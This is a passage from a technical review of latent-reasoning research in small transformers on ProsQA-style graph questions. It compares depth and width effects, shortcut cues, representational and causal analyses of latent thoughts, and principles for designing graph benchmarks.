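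The paper's main text and appendix also differ on the effect of depth. The main text concludes that adding layers doesn't lead the model to learn a shortcut, even at the depth and width of GPT-2. The appendix describes a "depth-dependent shortcut pattern", in which deeper models can extract the answer without latent thoughts. The average drop from removing the thoughts shrinks from 65 points with two layers to 17 points with twelve. The probe results support the appendix. On three-step questions, the 2- and 4-layer models move from node to node, while the target appears early in the 8- and 12-layer models, much as it does in fine-tuned GPT-2.

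The appendix draws on more runs, but calling the deep models shortcut learners may overstate what they learned. About half of the reduction in the gap between accuracy with and without thoughts comes from lower accuracy with them, and the other half comes from higher accuracy without them. The 12-layer models reach 71.7 percent accuracy, no better than a two-layer model that answers directly. They may have failed to learn the recurrent search and fallen back on a partial solution that doesn't require it.

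### Width and depth

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that width has a much larger effect than depth on whether a model learns latent reasoning. Their main evidence comes from models with about 15 million parameters each, where each deeper model is also narrower. The last column below adds the three-run results for models of the same depth at the full width of 768.

| Layers | Width | With thoughts | Without thoughts | With thoughts, width 768 |
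|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 | 96.0 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 | 96.9 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 | 83.4 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 | 71.7 |

In this experiment, adding layers lowers accuracy. At a fixed parameter count, accuracy falls from 96.0 percent with two layers to 72.4 percent with twelve. The deeper models are narrower to keep the parameter count fixed, but that can't explain the drop, because accuracy falls just as far in full-width models. Widening the 12-layer model from 320 to 768 leaves its accuracy almost unchanged.

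Width matters in shallow models. With two layers, accuracy rises from 67.1 percent at a width of 128 to 75.4 percent at 256, 91.6 percent at 384 and 96.7 percent at 768. Extra layers don't compensate for a very small width. The best model of width 64 or less has 12 layers and reaches 68.3 percent, and removing its thoughts lowers that by only about three points. These narrow models seem never to have learned to use their thoughts.

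Storage capacity alone probably doesn't set this limit. Training appears to need several times the roughly 120 dimensions the construction uses, perhaps because it has to find a solution from random weights, while the construction starts with one.

The failures also depend heavily on the training schedule. In Zhu and colleagues' own ablations, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers scored 98.8, 97.3 and 96.5 percent, but the 12-layer model scored only 67.4 percent. When they lengthened the first training stage from 150 to 400 epochs and halved the learning rate, the 12-layer model reached 99.6 percent.

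The effect of width is just as unstable. A two-layer model of width 384 scored 62.0 percent in their experiments but 91.6 percent in those of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues. Even at a width of 768, halving the learning rate lowered accuracy to 62.1 percent, and a longer first stage brought it back to 97.0 percent. With swings this large, results from a single training schedule can't show whether width or depth governs latent reasoning.

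### Does pretraining remove the alternatives?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ordinary text teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers. To test this, they gave Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, input vectors that mix $k$ randomly chosen tokens with equal weights:

$$\tilde e = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j.$$

In the pretrained model, the entropy measured at each layer with the logit lens fell sharply in the last layers for every $k$ tried. In a copy with random weights, it stayed near its maximum. Final-layer entropy fell gradually across checkpoints saved during pretraining, so the sharp drop across layers comes from pretraining rather than the architecture.

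This could affect Coconut directly, because the vector it feeds back is the last hidden state. If the last layers narrow the possibilities to one token, the next thought may receive little information beyond that token. The same entropy measurements fit this idea, since entropy is low at the latent positions of fine-tuned GPT-2 but higher at latent positions than in written reasoning in a two-layer model trained from scratch.

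But a vector that strongly favours one token can still contain information about several nodes. The random-weight copy is a weak control here because an untrained model gives a spread-out prediction for almost any input, including a single token. The two-layer models were also trained to predict gold nodes they couldn't always identify, which encouraged high entropy at those positions.

Another experiment used Soft Thinking, which feeds a pretrained model an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's own probabilities, without further training. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, replacing such a mixture with its most likely token barely changed the hidden states. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. But the mixtures were already close to single tokens, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a two-token mixture weighted 96 and 4 percent.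 Equally weighted mixtures, which are not close to single tokens, also collapsed toward the most likely token in the middle layers.

These experiments make pretraining a plausible cause, but none of them varies pretraining in a Coconut model on ProsQA while keeping everything else the same.

### Which differences the experiments isolate

The fine-tuned models and the models trained from scratch differ in at least five ways:

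| Difference | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Trained from scratch | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | ordinary text | none, or written graph solutions | indirect, from other models and methods |
| Input | English, with names split into several tokens | one token per node | none |
| Text to produce after the thoughts | all remaining steps and the answer | one node, or the answer | none |
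| Solution length | three to six hops | three or four hops in Zhu and colleagues' data | partial |
| Layers | 12 | 2 to 12 | some, but confounded by training failures |

Shorter solutions are the easiest explanation to discount, because on three- and four-step questions fine-tuned GPT-2 also favours the target early. The length of the test questions therefore doesn't produce the contrast, but the longer questions in GPT-2's training set could still have influenced what it learned.

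Only the models trained from scratch have to name a node at the latent positions. This difference in training target deserves more attention than it has received, because it could produce a visible frontier in one kind of model and not in the other, even without any difference in pretraining.

Symbolic input could have a similar effect, because one layer can easily copy the ends of each edge and the next can follow the edges. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in a four-layer model too, with copying in the first layer and reachable nodes standing out from the second layer onward. A model reading English must first assemble node names from several tokens.

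Testing the 12-layer model with 99.6 percent accuracy could help separate these causes, because it has the depth and width of GPT-2 but no pretraining. If it favours the target from the first thought and still answers correctly under two-candidate scoring without its thoughts, depth alone could account for the early answers in GPT-2. If its thoughts follow the frontier and its accuracy falls to about 50 percent without them, depth is not enough. Training a pretrained GPT-2 on the symbolic questions with the node-by-node curriculum would then show whether pretraining makes the difference.

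## Ways to answer without searching, and graphs designed to prevent them

Fine-tuned GPT-2 answers ProsQA questions about as well without its latent thoughts as with them, so it must have another way to find the answer. It could trace paths backward from the two candidates, tell the two families of concepts apart, or follow the full path of three to six hops within the layers of one forward pass. Researchers have found similar methods in other models, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues leave open which one GPT-2 uses. Two newer data sets, ProsQA-Ext and Deep ProsQA, remove some of these methods.

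### Tracing back from the candidates

A model can work out whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus by starting from each candidate and following the arrows in reverse:

| Steps back | From lempus | From scrompus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | brimpus | rorpus |
| 2 | terpus, gerpus | shumpus, rempus |
| 3 | Tom, terpus | Davis, Alex, shumpus |
| 4 | Tom | Davis |

Lempus leads back to Tom in three steps. Scrompus leads back only to Davis and Alex, who have no parents, so Tom can't be a scrompus. Either result is enough to answer the question, because exactly one candidate is correct. Tracing back from lempus passes through four nodes, while a forward search from Tom reaches eight.

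The advantage is clearest on a tree, where every node has at most one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a model can get from a goal to the root of a tree just by chaining edges. To write the path from the root, it has to find the backward path and then reverse it. ProsQA concepts can have several parents, so a model tracing backward sometimes has to keep multiple nodes, such as terpus and gerpus here, in memory.

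Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found backward tracing in a trained model. They trained a six-layer transformer to write the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to a goal leaf, given the tree's shuffled edges, the goal and the root. It solved 99.7 percent of 15,000 unseen trees. Its first layer copies the source of each edge to the position of the edge's destination, much as the first layer does in Zhu and colleagues' hand-built construction. The model also copies the goal to the position where it will write the next node. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the current node and fetches that edge's source, moving one level up the tree.

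To test this account, they replaced the output of each layer's attention head with its output on a different tree. The two trees had the same node at the height the head should have reached, so the swap should not hurt performance if the head passes along only that node. On paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100 percent of its performance. On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the partial paths. When that isn't enough, it checks which of the current node's children are leaves.

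These results show that a transformer can learn to trace backward within its layers, but not that GPT-2 does so on ProsQA, where nodes can have several parents and the model chooses between two candidates.

### How many hops fit into one pass

If GPT-2 climbed one level per layer after the first, its 12 layers could cover 11 hops, nearly twice the longest ProsQA solution.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove a much higher limit for a simplified transformer. With $L$ layers, it can determine which nodes are connected in any graph whose diameter is at most $3^L$. The range triples with each layer because attention multiplies three terms (queries, keys and values), and each term can span all the hops covered by earlier layers. They also prove the limit is exact if the weights are not negative. The two- and three-layer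 models they trained were reliable only for nodes up to 9 and 27 hops apart, respectively, which matches the formula.

For 12 layers, the formula gives 531,441 hops. This number doesn't apply directly to GPT-2, because the simplified model receives a complete table of undirected connections, while GPT-2 has to extract directed edges from sentences. But it means a task designer can't assume a path is too long for one pass just because it has more hops than the model has layers.

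A model that could represent the right algorithm may still learn something else. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs, and the models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, the models got almost no graph completely right, even though every path was within their nine-hop range. They had learned to treat two nodes as connected if both had many edges. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training graphs that were too deep for the model, which reinforce edge counting. Graphs within its range reinforce the right algorithm, and models trained only on those graphs learned it.

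### Shortcuts and valid algorithms

The word "shortcut" best fits a method that exploits a regularity in how the generator builds its graphs and fails on graphs without it, though Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use it for GPT-2's one-pass answer. Backward tracing is a valid algorithm because it works on any graph within its range. In Tom's question it follows three edges in sequence, as a forward search does, so a model that traces backward within its layers performs real multi-hop computation without needing latent thoughts.

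The two families in ProsQA offer a shortcut that depends on the generator. A model could ignore the direction of the arrows and pick the candidate closer to Tom. Lempus is three links from Tom, and scrompus is six, by way of terpus, fompus, Davis, shumpus and rorpus. This method gives the right answer here, but adding the sentence "Every rorpus is a dumpus" would put scrompus three links away too. Tom still couldn't reach scrompus by following the arrows, because dumpus has no outgoing arrows.

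The table lists the routes and the models in which researchers have found them.

| Route | Valid on any graph in range? | Where researchers have found it |
|---|---|---|
| tracing back within the layers | yes | Brinkmann and colleagues' model, on binary trees |
| combining hops in one pass | yes | Ye and colleagues' models, on undirected graphs |
| counting the candidates' incoming edges | no | Cheng and Zhang's direct and pause-token models, on ProsQA-Ext |
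| counting the edges of the start node's children | no | Cheng and Zhang's chain-of-thought model, on ProsQA-Ext |
| comparing the families while ignoring direction | no | no model discussed here |
| a one-pass answer by an unknown method | unknown | fine-tuned GPT-2, on ProsQA |

The ablations by Hao and colleagues give some evidence about the last row. If a simple regularity could solve ProsQA, a GPT-2 trained only on questions and answers should find it, but that model does far worse than one trained on the staged curriculum without latent thoughts. The written steps therefore seem to teach the model something closer to following paths, which favours a valid algorithm. This evidence is indirect because the curriculum might also help a model find a subtle regularity.

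### ProsQA-Ext

In September 2026, Cheng and Zhang used an extended version of ProsQA to compare five small models that differ in what happens between the question and the answer. Each model has four layers, four attention heads per layer and hidden states of 256 numbers. All five start from random weights.

| Model | Between question and answer | What it can attend to when it answers |
|---|---|---|
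| Direct | nothing | the question |
| Chain-of-thought | a written proof along the shortest path | the question and the proof |
| Pause-token | six copies of one learned embedding | the question and the pause positions |
| Full-latent | six latent thoughts | the question and the thoughts |
| Bottleneck-latent | six latent thoughts | the thoughts alone |

The full-latent model resembles Coconut but has no staged curriculum. Neither latent model is ever given a written solution or required to name an intermediate node. This removes a major problem with earlier evidence of search, which came from models whose training rewarded naming nodes in the order a search would reach them.

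Hao and colleagues found that latent thoughts without a curriculum were no better than answering directly, but Cheng and Zhang's latent models solve nearly every question within the trained range. Cheng and Zhang trained on 400,000 questions, about 22 times as many as ProsQA has. This may explain the difference, but their models also start from random weights.

The training questions take three to six hops and match ProsQA's mix of graph sizes, solution lengths and numbers of shortest paths. For validation and testing at these depths, Cheng and Zhang reused ProsQA's own graphs with new node labels and a new sentence order. For questions of $H$ = 7 to 12 hops, they wrote a separate generator:

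1. It builds two separate chains of $H$ edges each.
2. It gives each side $13 - H$ extra nodes. The first hangs from the root of the chain, and the others hang from nodes inside the chain or from earlier extra nodes.
3. It adds edges that lead into extra nodes, without creating cycles, until the graph has 38 edges.
4. It chooses one chain for the question. The root of that chain is the start, its end is the correct answer, and the end of the other chain is the wrong answer.

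Both candidates are $H$ hops from a root and have exactly one parent, so a model cannot tell them apart by their distance from a root or their number of incoming edges. The questions are also about as long as ProsQA's, which average 36 edges.

But because the graphs have a fixed size, deeper ones have fewer branches. A 7-hop question has six extra nodes on each side, while a 12-hop question has only one. The deepest questions therefore mostly test whether a model can follow a long chain and provide little evidence about whether it can hold many nodes at once.

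Backward tracing is also very easy on these graphs. The added edges never lead into the chains, so every chain node after the root has one parent and a backward trace never branches. Even a model tracing forward could stay on the chain by picking nodes with only one incoming edge. The extra nodes average two incoming edges in a 7-hop graph and seven in a 12-hop graph.

### Accuracy and the edge-counting shortcuts

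On questions of three to six hops, both latent models are almost perfect and the pause-token model is close behind. The chain-of-thought model is accurate overall but gets worse as solutions get longer. The direct model does worst, and its accuracy varies between training runs.

On 7 to 12 hops, the bottleneck-latent model is slightly ahead of the full-latent model, and both clearly beat the pause-token and direct models. The chain-of-thought model drops to last, perhaps because it has to write longer proofs than any in its training data.

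Cheng and Zhang looked for shortcuts that might explain why the models without latent thoughts do well only at trained depths. In the graphs that follow ProsQA's distribution, the correct candidate tends to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one. The start node's children that lead to the correct answer also tend to have fewer incoming and more outgoing edges than its other children. The first cue doesn't help in Tom's question, because lempus and scrompus both have one incoming edge. A model following the second cue would pick terpus, which has four outgoing edges, over dumpus, which has none.

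ProsQA's published algorithm treats the two families alike, so the first cue must come from a later step, which could be the discarding of questions with short solutions. A concept with more incoming edges is more likely to be close to the person, so this filter would remove many correct answers that have several incoming edges, while the wrong answer doesn't have to pass it.

To test whether the models use these cues, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of questions that differ in only one cue. In one set, they redirected one or two edges from outside the solution path to either the correct or the wrong candidate. This strongly affected the accuracy of the direct and pause-token models, affected the latent models much less, and hardly affected the chain-of-thought model. In the other set, they moved edges between the start node's two children. The chain-of-thought model often changed both its first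 step and its final answer, while the other models changed little.

The 7-to-12-hop questions are deeper than the training questions, but they also lack the cue that the direct and pause-token models rely on. Those models might therefore do badly on short questions from the new generator too. Testing all five models on such questions would show how much of the drop comes from depth.

### Comparing model states with frontiers

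Cheng and Zhang looked for a search in the models' vectors using representational similarity analysis, which checks whether questions with similar frontiers also produce similar vectors. Suppose the second frontier is {3, 7} in one question, {3, 9} in another and {5, 8} in a third. Only the first two share a node. If a thought encodes the second frontier, those two questions should produce the most similar vectors at that thought.

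For each depth $d$, the method represents every question's frontier as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per node label, and measures the difference between every pair of lists. It also measures the difference between every pair of the questions' vectors at each position $t$ in the model. The score $R_d(t)$ is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of differences, which measures how well their rankings agree. The method doesn't use the output layer, so it can detect a frontier that the model stores in a form the output layer can't decode.

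If a model searches, early thoughts should match shallow frontiers best and later thoughts should match deeper ones. Cheng and Zhang summarise this tendency in a number they call diagonality. Within each depth, they rank the scores across positions and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, which gives $r_d(t)$. They then compute three sums:

- $S_{\text{static}}$ is the highest total from using one position for all depths.
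- $S_{\text{top}}$ is the total from using the best position for each depth, in any order.
- $S_{\text{fwd}}$ is the highest total from positions that never move backward as depth increases.

The score is

$$\text{Diagonality} = \frac{S_{\text{fwd}} - S_{\text{static}}}{S_{\text{top}} - S_{\text{static}}},$$

or 0 if the denominator is 0. Here is an invented example with three depths and three positions:

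| Depth | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The best single position is the second, with a total of 2. Choosing the best position for each depth gives a total of 3, and these positions are in forward order, so diagonality is $(3 - 2)/(3 - 2) = 1$. If the rows for depths 1 and 3 were swapped, no forward path would have a higher total than the second position alone, and the score would be 0.

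Diagonality measures only the order of the correlations, as Cheng and Zhang note. Correlations of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 give the same ranks as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so a high score can come from a very weak match. Random data would also score above zero on average, because the calculation picks the best forward path after the fact. Comparing models is therefore more informative than interpreting one score alone.

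The bottleneck-latent model has the highest and most consistent diagonality, followed by the full-latent model. These two stand out most clearly from the others on problems with 7 to 12 hops. The chain-of-thought model matches the frontiers to some extent, as expected, since it learns to write proofs. The direct and pause-token models show almost no ordered match with the frontiers. The pause-token model is the fairest baseline because it has about as many positions as the latent models.

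Cheng and Zhang ran the same analysis for backward tracing, using the combined ancestors of both candidates at each number of steps back. They found no consistent pattern in any model. But they compared only the last position of the question and the positions after it, so they could have missed a model that traced backward earlier, at the positions where the question names the candidates.

### Swapping edges and transplanting thoughts

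The correlations can't show that the model uses these frontiers, so Cheng and Zhang also intervened on the thoughts. They made a twin of each question by swapping the destinations of two edges at the same depth, one on each chain. In Tom's question, they could redirect the edge from brimpus to scrompus and the edge from rorpus to lempus. Every node would keep its number of incoming and outgoing edges, but the correct answer would change to scrompus.

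They then ran the model on both questions, replaced the original question's thought at step $t$ with the twin's, and let the model compute the remaining thoughts with the original graph still in context. They measured how often this switched the model's answer to the twin's.

If the model searches forward, the twin's thought contains the same nodes as the original's until the search reaches the swapped edge, so transplanting it before then should have no effect. Once the search has passed that edge, the twin's thought contains nodes from the other chain, and following the original graph from those nodes leads to the other candidate. Transplants should therefore take effect at early thoughts when the swapped edge is near the start, and only at later thoughts when it is further along.

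If the model had the answer from the beginning, a transplant should work from the first thought on, regardless of the swap's depth. If the thoughts instead traced backward from the candidates, swaps near the candidates should take effect first.

The pattern that a forward search predicts is clear in the bottleneck-latent model, less clear in the full-latent model, and absent in the pause-token model. The bottleneck model has to use its thoughts because it can attend to nothing else when it answers. The more important finding is that the timing depends on the depth of the swap, which the bottleneck alone wouldn't produce.

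The search doesn't move exactly one hop per thought. Six thoughts would have to cover two hops each to solve a 12-hop question. Cheng and Zhang call the process a "soft" loop and predicted that a model with such a loop would tolerate one thought more or fewer. The bottleneck model was about as accurate with five or seven thoughts as with six, while the full-latent model was sensitive to removing a thought and the pause-token model to adding one.

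### The circuit in the bottleneck model

To find the parts responsible, Cheng and Zhang replaced the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward steps with average values, one component at a time, as long as the model's choices stayed nearly the same. This left eight of the 20 components. On separate questions of 7 to 12 hops, these eight made the same choice as the full model 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent for eight randomly chosen components. The model with only the original eight removed matched the full model 52.7 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

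Transplanting a thought also changes the reduced model's answers. On 8-hop questions with a swap at depth 4, it raised the share of answers that matched the twin by up to 63.9 percentage points, compared with 69.9 in the full model.

One head in the last layer finds edges by their source and retrieves their destination, as the second layer does in the construction by Zhu and colleagues. Cheng and Zhang found that changing the sources of edges affected the answer mainly through the head's keys, while changing the destinations affected it mainly through the values. The feed-forward step in the same layer helps turn what the head retrieves into the next thought. These results are good evidence that the model follows edges from the nodes in one thought to compute those in the next.

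The model also compares its thoughts with the candidates. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the head's query with one from a search that began at the other chain's root, the correct candidate's score fell relative to the wrong one's. The same happened when they took the candidates' keys from a graph with the two candidates swapped. Making both changes restored the correct candidate's lead.

The candidate positions therefore already contain information about where each candidate sits in the graph. The model may do part of the search backward from the candidates while it reads the question, so the forward search only has to meet the result. This could help explain how six thoughts cover 12 hops, but Cheng and Zhang did not test it.

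The model also makes many mistakes on some of these graphs. For one test of how it produces the answer, Cheng and Zhang needed pairs of graphs with opposite answers where the model was right on both. Only 43 of 96 pairs qualified. The model got at least one answer wrong in each of the other 53, so its accuracy on these questions was at most about 72 percent.

Most of the causal evidence comes from a model that can't attend to the question when it answers. Coconut and the full-latent model both can, and the evidence of search in the full-latent model is weaker. The experiments therefore show that training on answers alone can produce a forward search across latent thoughts, at least when the model must answer from those thoughts alone. They provide less support for the claim that Coconut works this way.

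### Deep ProsQA

Niu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) built Deep ProsQA in *Plan Canvas* to test written reasoning on longer proofs. Each question has two chains of equal length, from 4 to 12 steps, and each length is equally common. When the chains have length $L$, each side has $L$ concepts in its chain and eight dead ends, for a total of $2L + 16$ concepts. Unlike in ProsQA-Ext, the number of dead ends doesn't shrink as the chains grow.

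Each dead end has one or two parents on its own side. Further edges run from the wrong side to the correct side, but never the other way. A breadth-first search confirms the distance to the correct answer in every question.

| Choice | Cue it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| equal chains | distance from the root | both chains can be traced backward |
| equal numbers of proofs at each length | one typical depth to bet on | training and test questions have the same depths |
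| eight dead ends on each side | size of the family | each candidate still belongs to its own side |
| edges between the sides | complete separation of the families | the edges run in only one direction |

The design in the last row creates a new cue. Concepts on the correct side have extra incoming edges, and only the correct candidate can have ancestors on both sides. A model could learn to prefer the candidate with more ancestors without checking whether the named person is one of them.

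Niu and colleagues tested a language flow, a model that starts from noise and refines all positions of its output together. When it answered directly, it scored 87.6 percent on ProsQA and 57.7 percent on Deep ProsQA, where guessing gives 50. This suggests the new graphs are much harder to solve by the methods that work on ProsQA. But the missing cues, the longer proofs, or both could explain the drop. The direct answer also isn't a one-pass baseline, because the model refines its output over 64 rounds.

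Training the model to write a path as well as an answer raised accuracy, but the path was often wrong. When the answer came before the path, the model answered 80.2 percent of questions correctly but wrote a valid path for only 38.5 percent. When it didn't write a valid path, it still chose the right candidate about 68 percent of the time, so it must have used either a remaining cue or some computation that the written path didn't reflect. Niu and colleagues did not test a model with latent thoughts, so Deep ProsQA does not yet provide evidence about them.

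### Rules for a graph task

The number of hops should exceed what the model can cover in one forward pass. Layer count is a poor guide to this limit, since a four-layer model would cover 3 hops if it climbed one level per layer but 81 by the formula of Ye and colleagues. A safer approach is to train direct and pause-token models on the same graphs and find the depth at which their accuracy falls to chance. The model under test should still be able to solve the training questions, because graphs that are too deep can teach it to count edges.

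The two candidates should match in distance from a root, number of incoming edges and number of ancestors. The nodes along the two chains should match in the same ways, or a model could recognise the right branch without following it to the end. Twin questions like those of Cheng and Zhang are a good check. If a swap changes the answer but preserves every edge count, a model that relies on edge counts will give both versions the same answer and get one wrong. Counting a pair as solved only when both answers are correct also lowers the score for guessing from 50 to 25 percent.

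Edge swaps don't remove the family cue, because the swapped candidate moves to the other family. Removing the cue requires links between the two families in both directions that never complete a path to the wrong answer. In Tom's question, "Every rorpus is a dumpus" and "Every yerpus is a timpus" would add one link in each direction. Tom still couldn't reach scrompus, because dumpus and timpus have no outgoing edges.

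Backward tracing is harder to prevent because it works on any graph with named candidates. A designer could show the candidates only after the last latent thought. The model would also have to lose access to the graph at that point, as the bottleneck model does, because otherwise it could trace backward while answering. With both changes, the model would have to store enough in its thoughts to check any concept the question might name, so the task would directly test whether the thoughts store the set of reachable concepts.

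Finally, the test should include depths that never appear in training, with the same generator, amount of branching and cues at every depth. ProsQA-Ext includes unseen depths, but it also changes the generator, and its deepest graphs have fewer branches. Deep ProsQA keeps the number of dead ends constant but uses the same depths for training and testing. A data set combining the two designs could use chains of 4 to 6 steps for training and 7 to 12 for testing, all with eight dead ends per side. A drop in accuracy would then be easier to attribute to depth.
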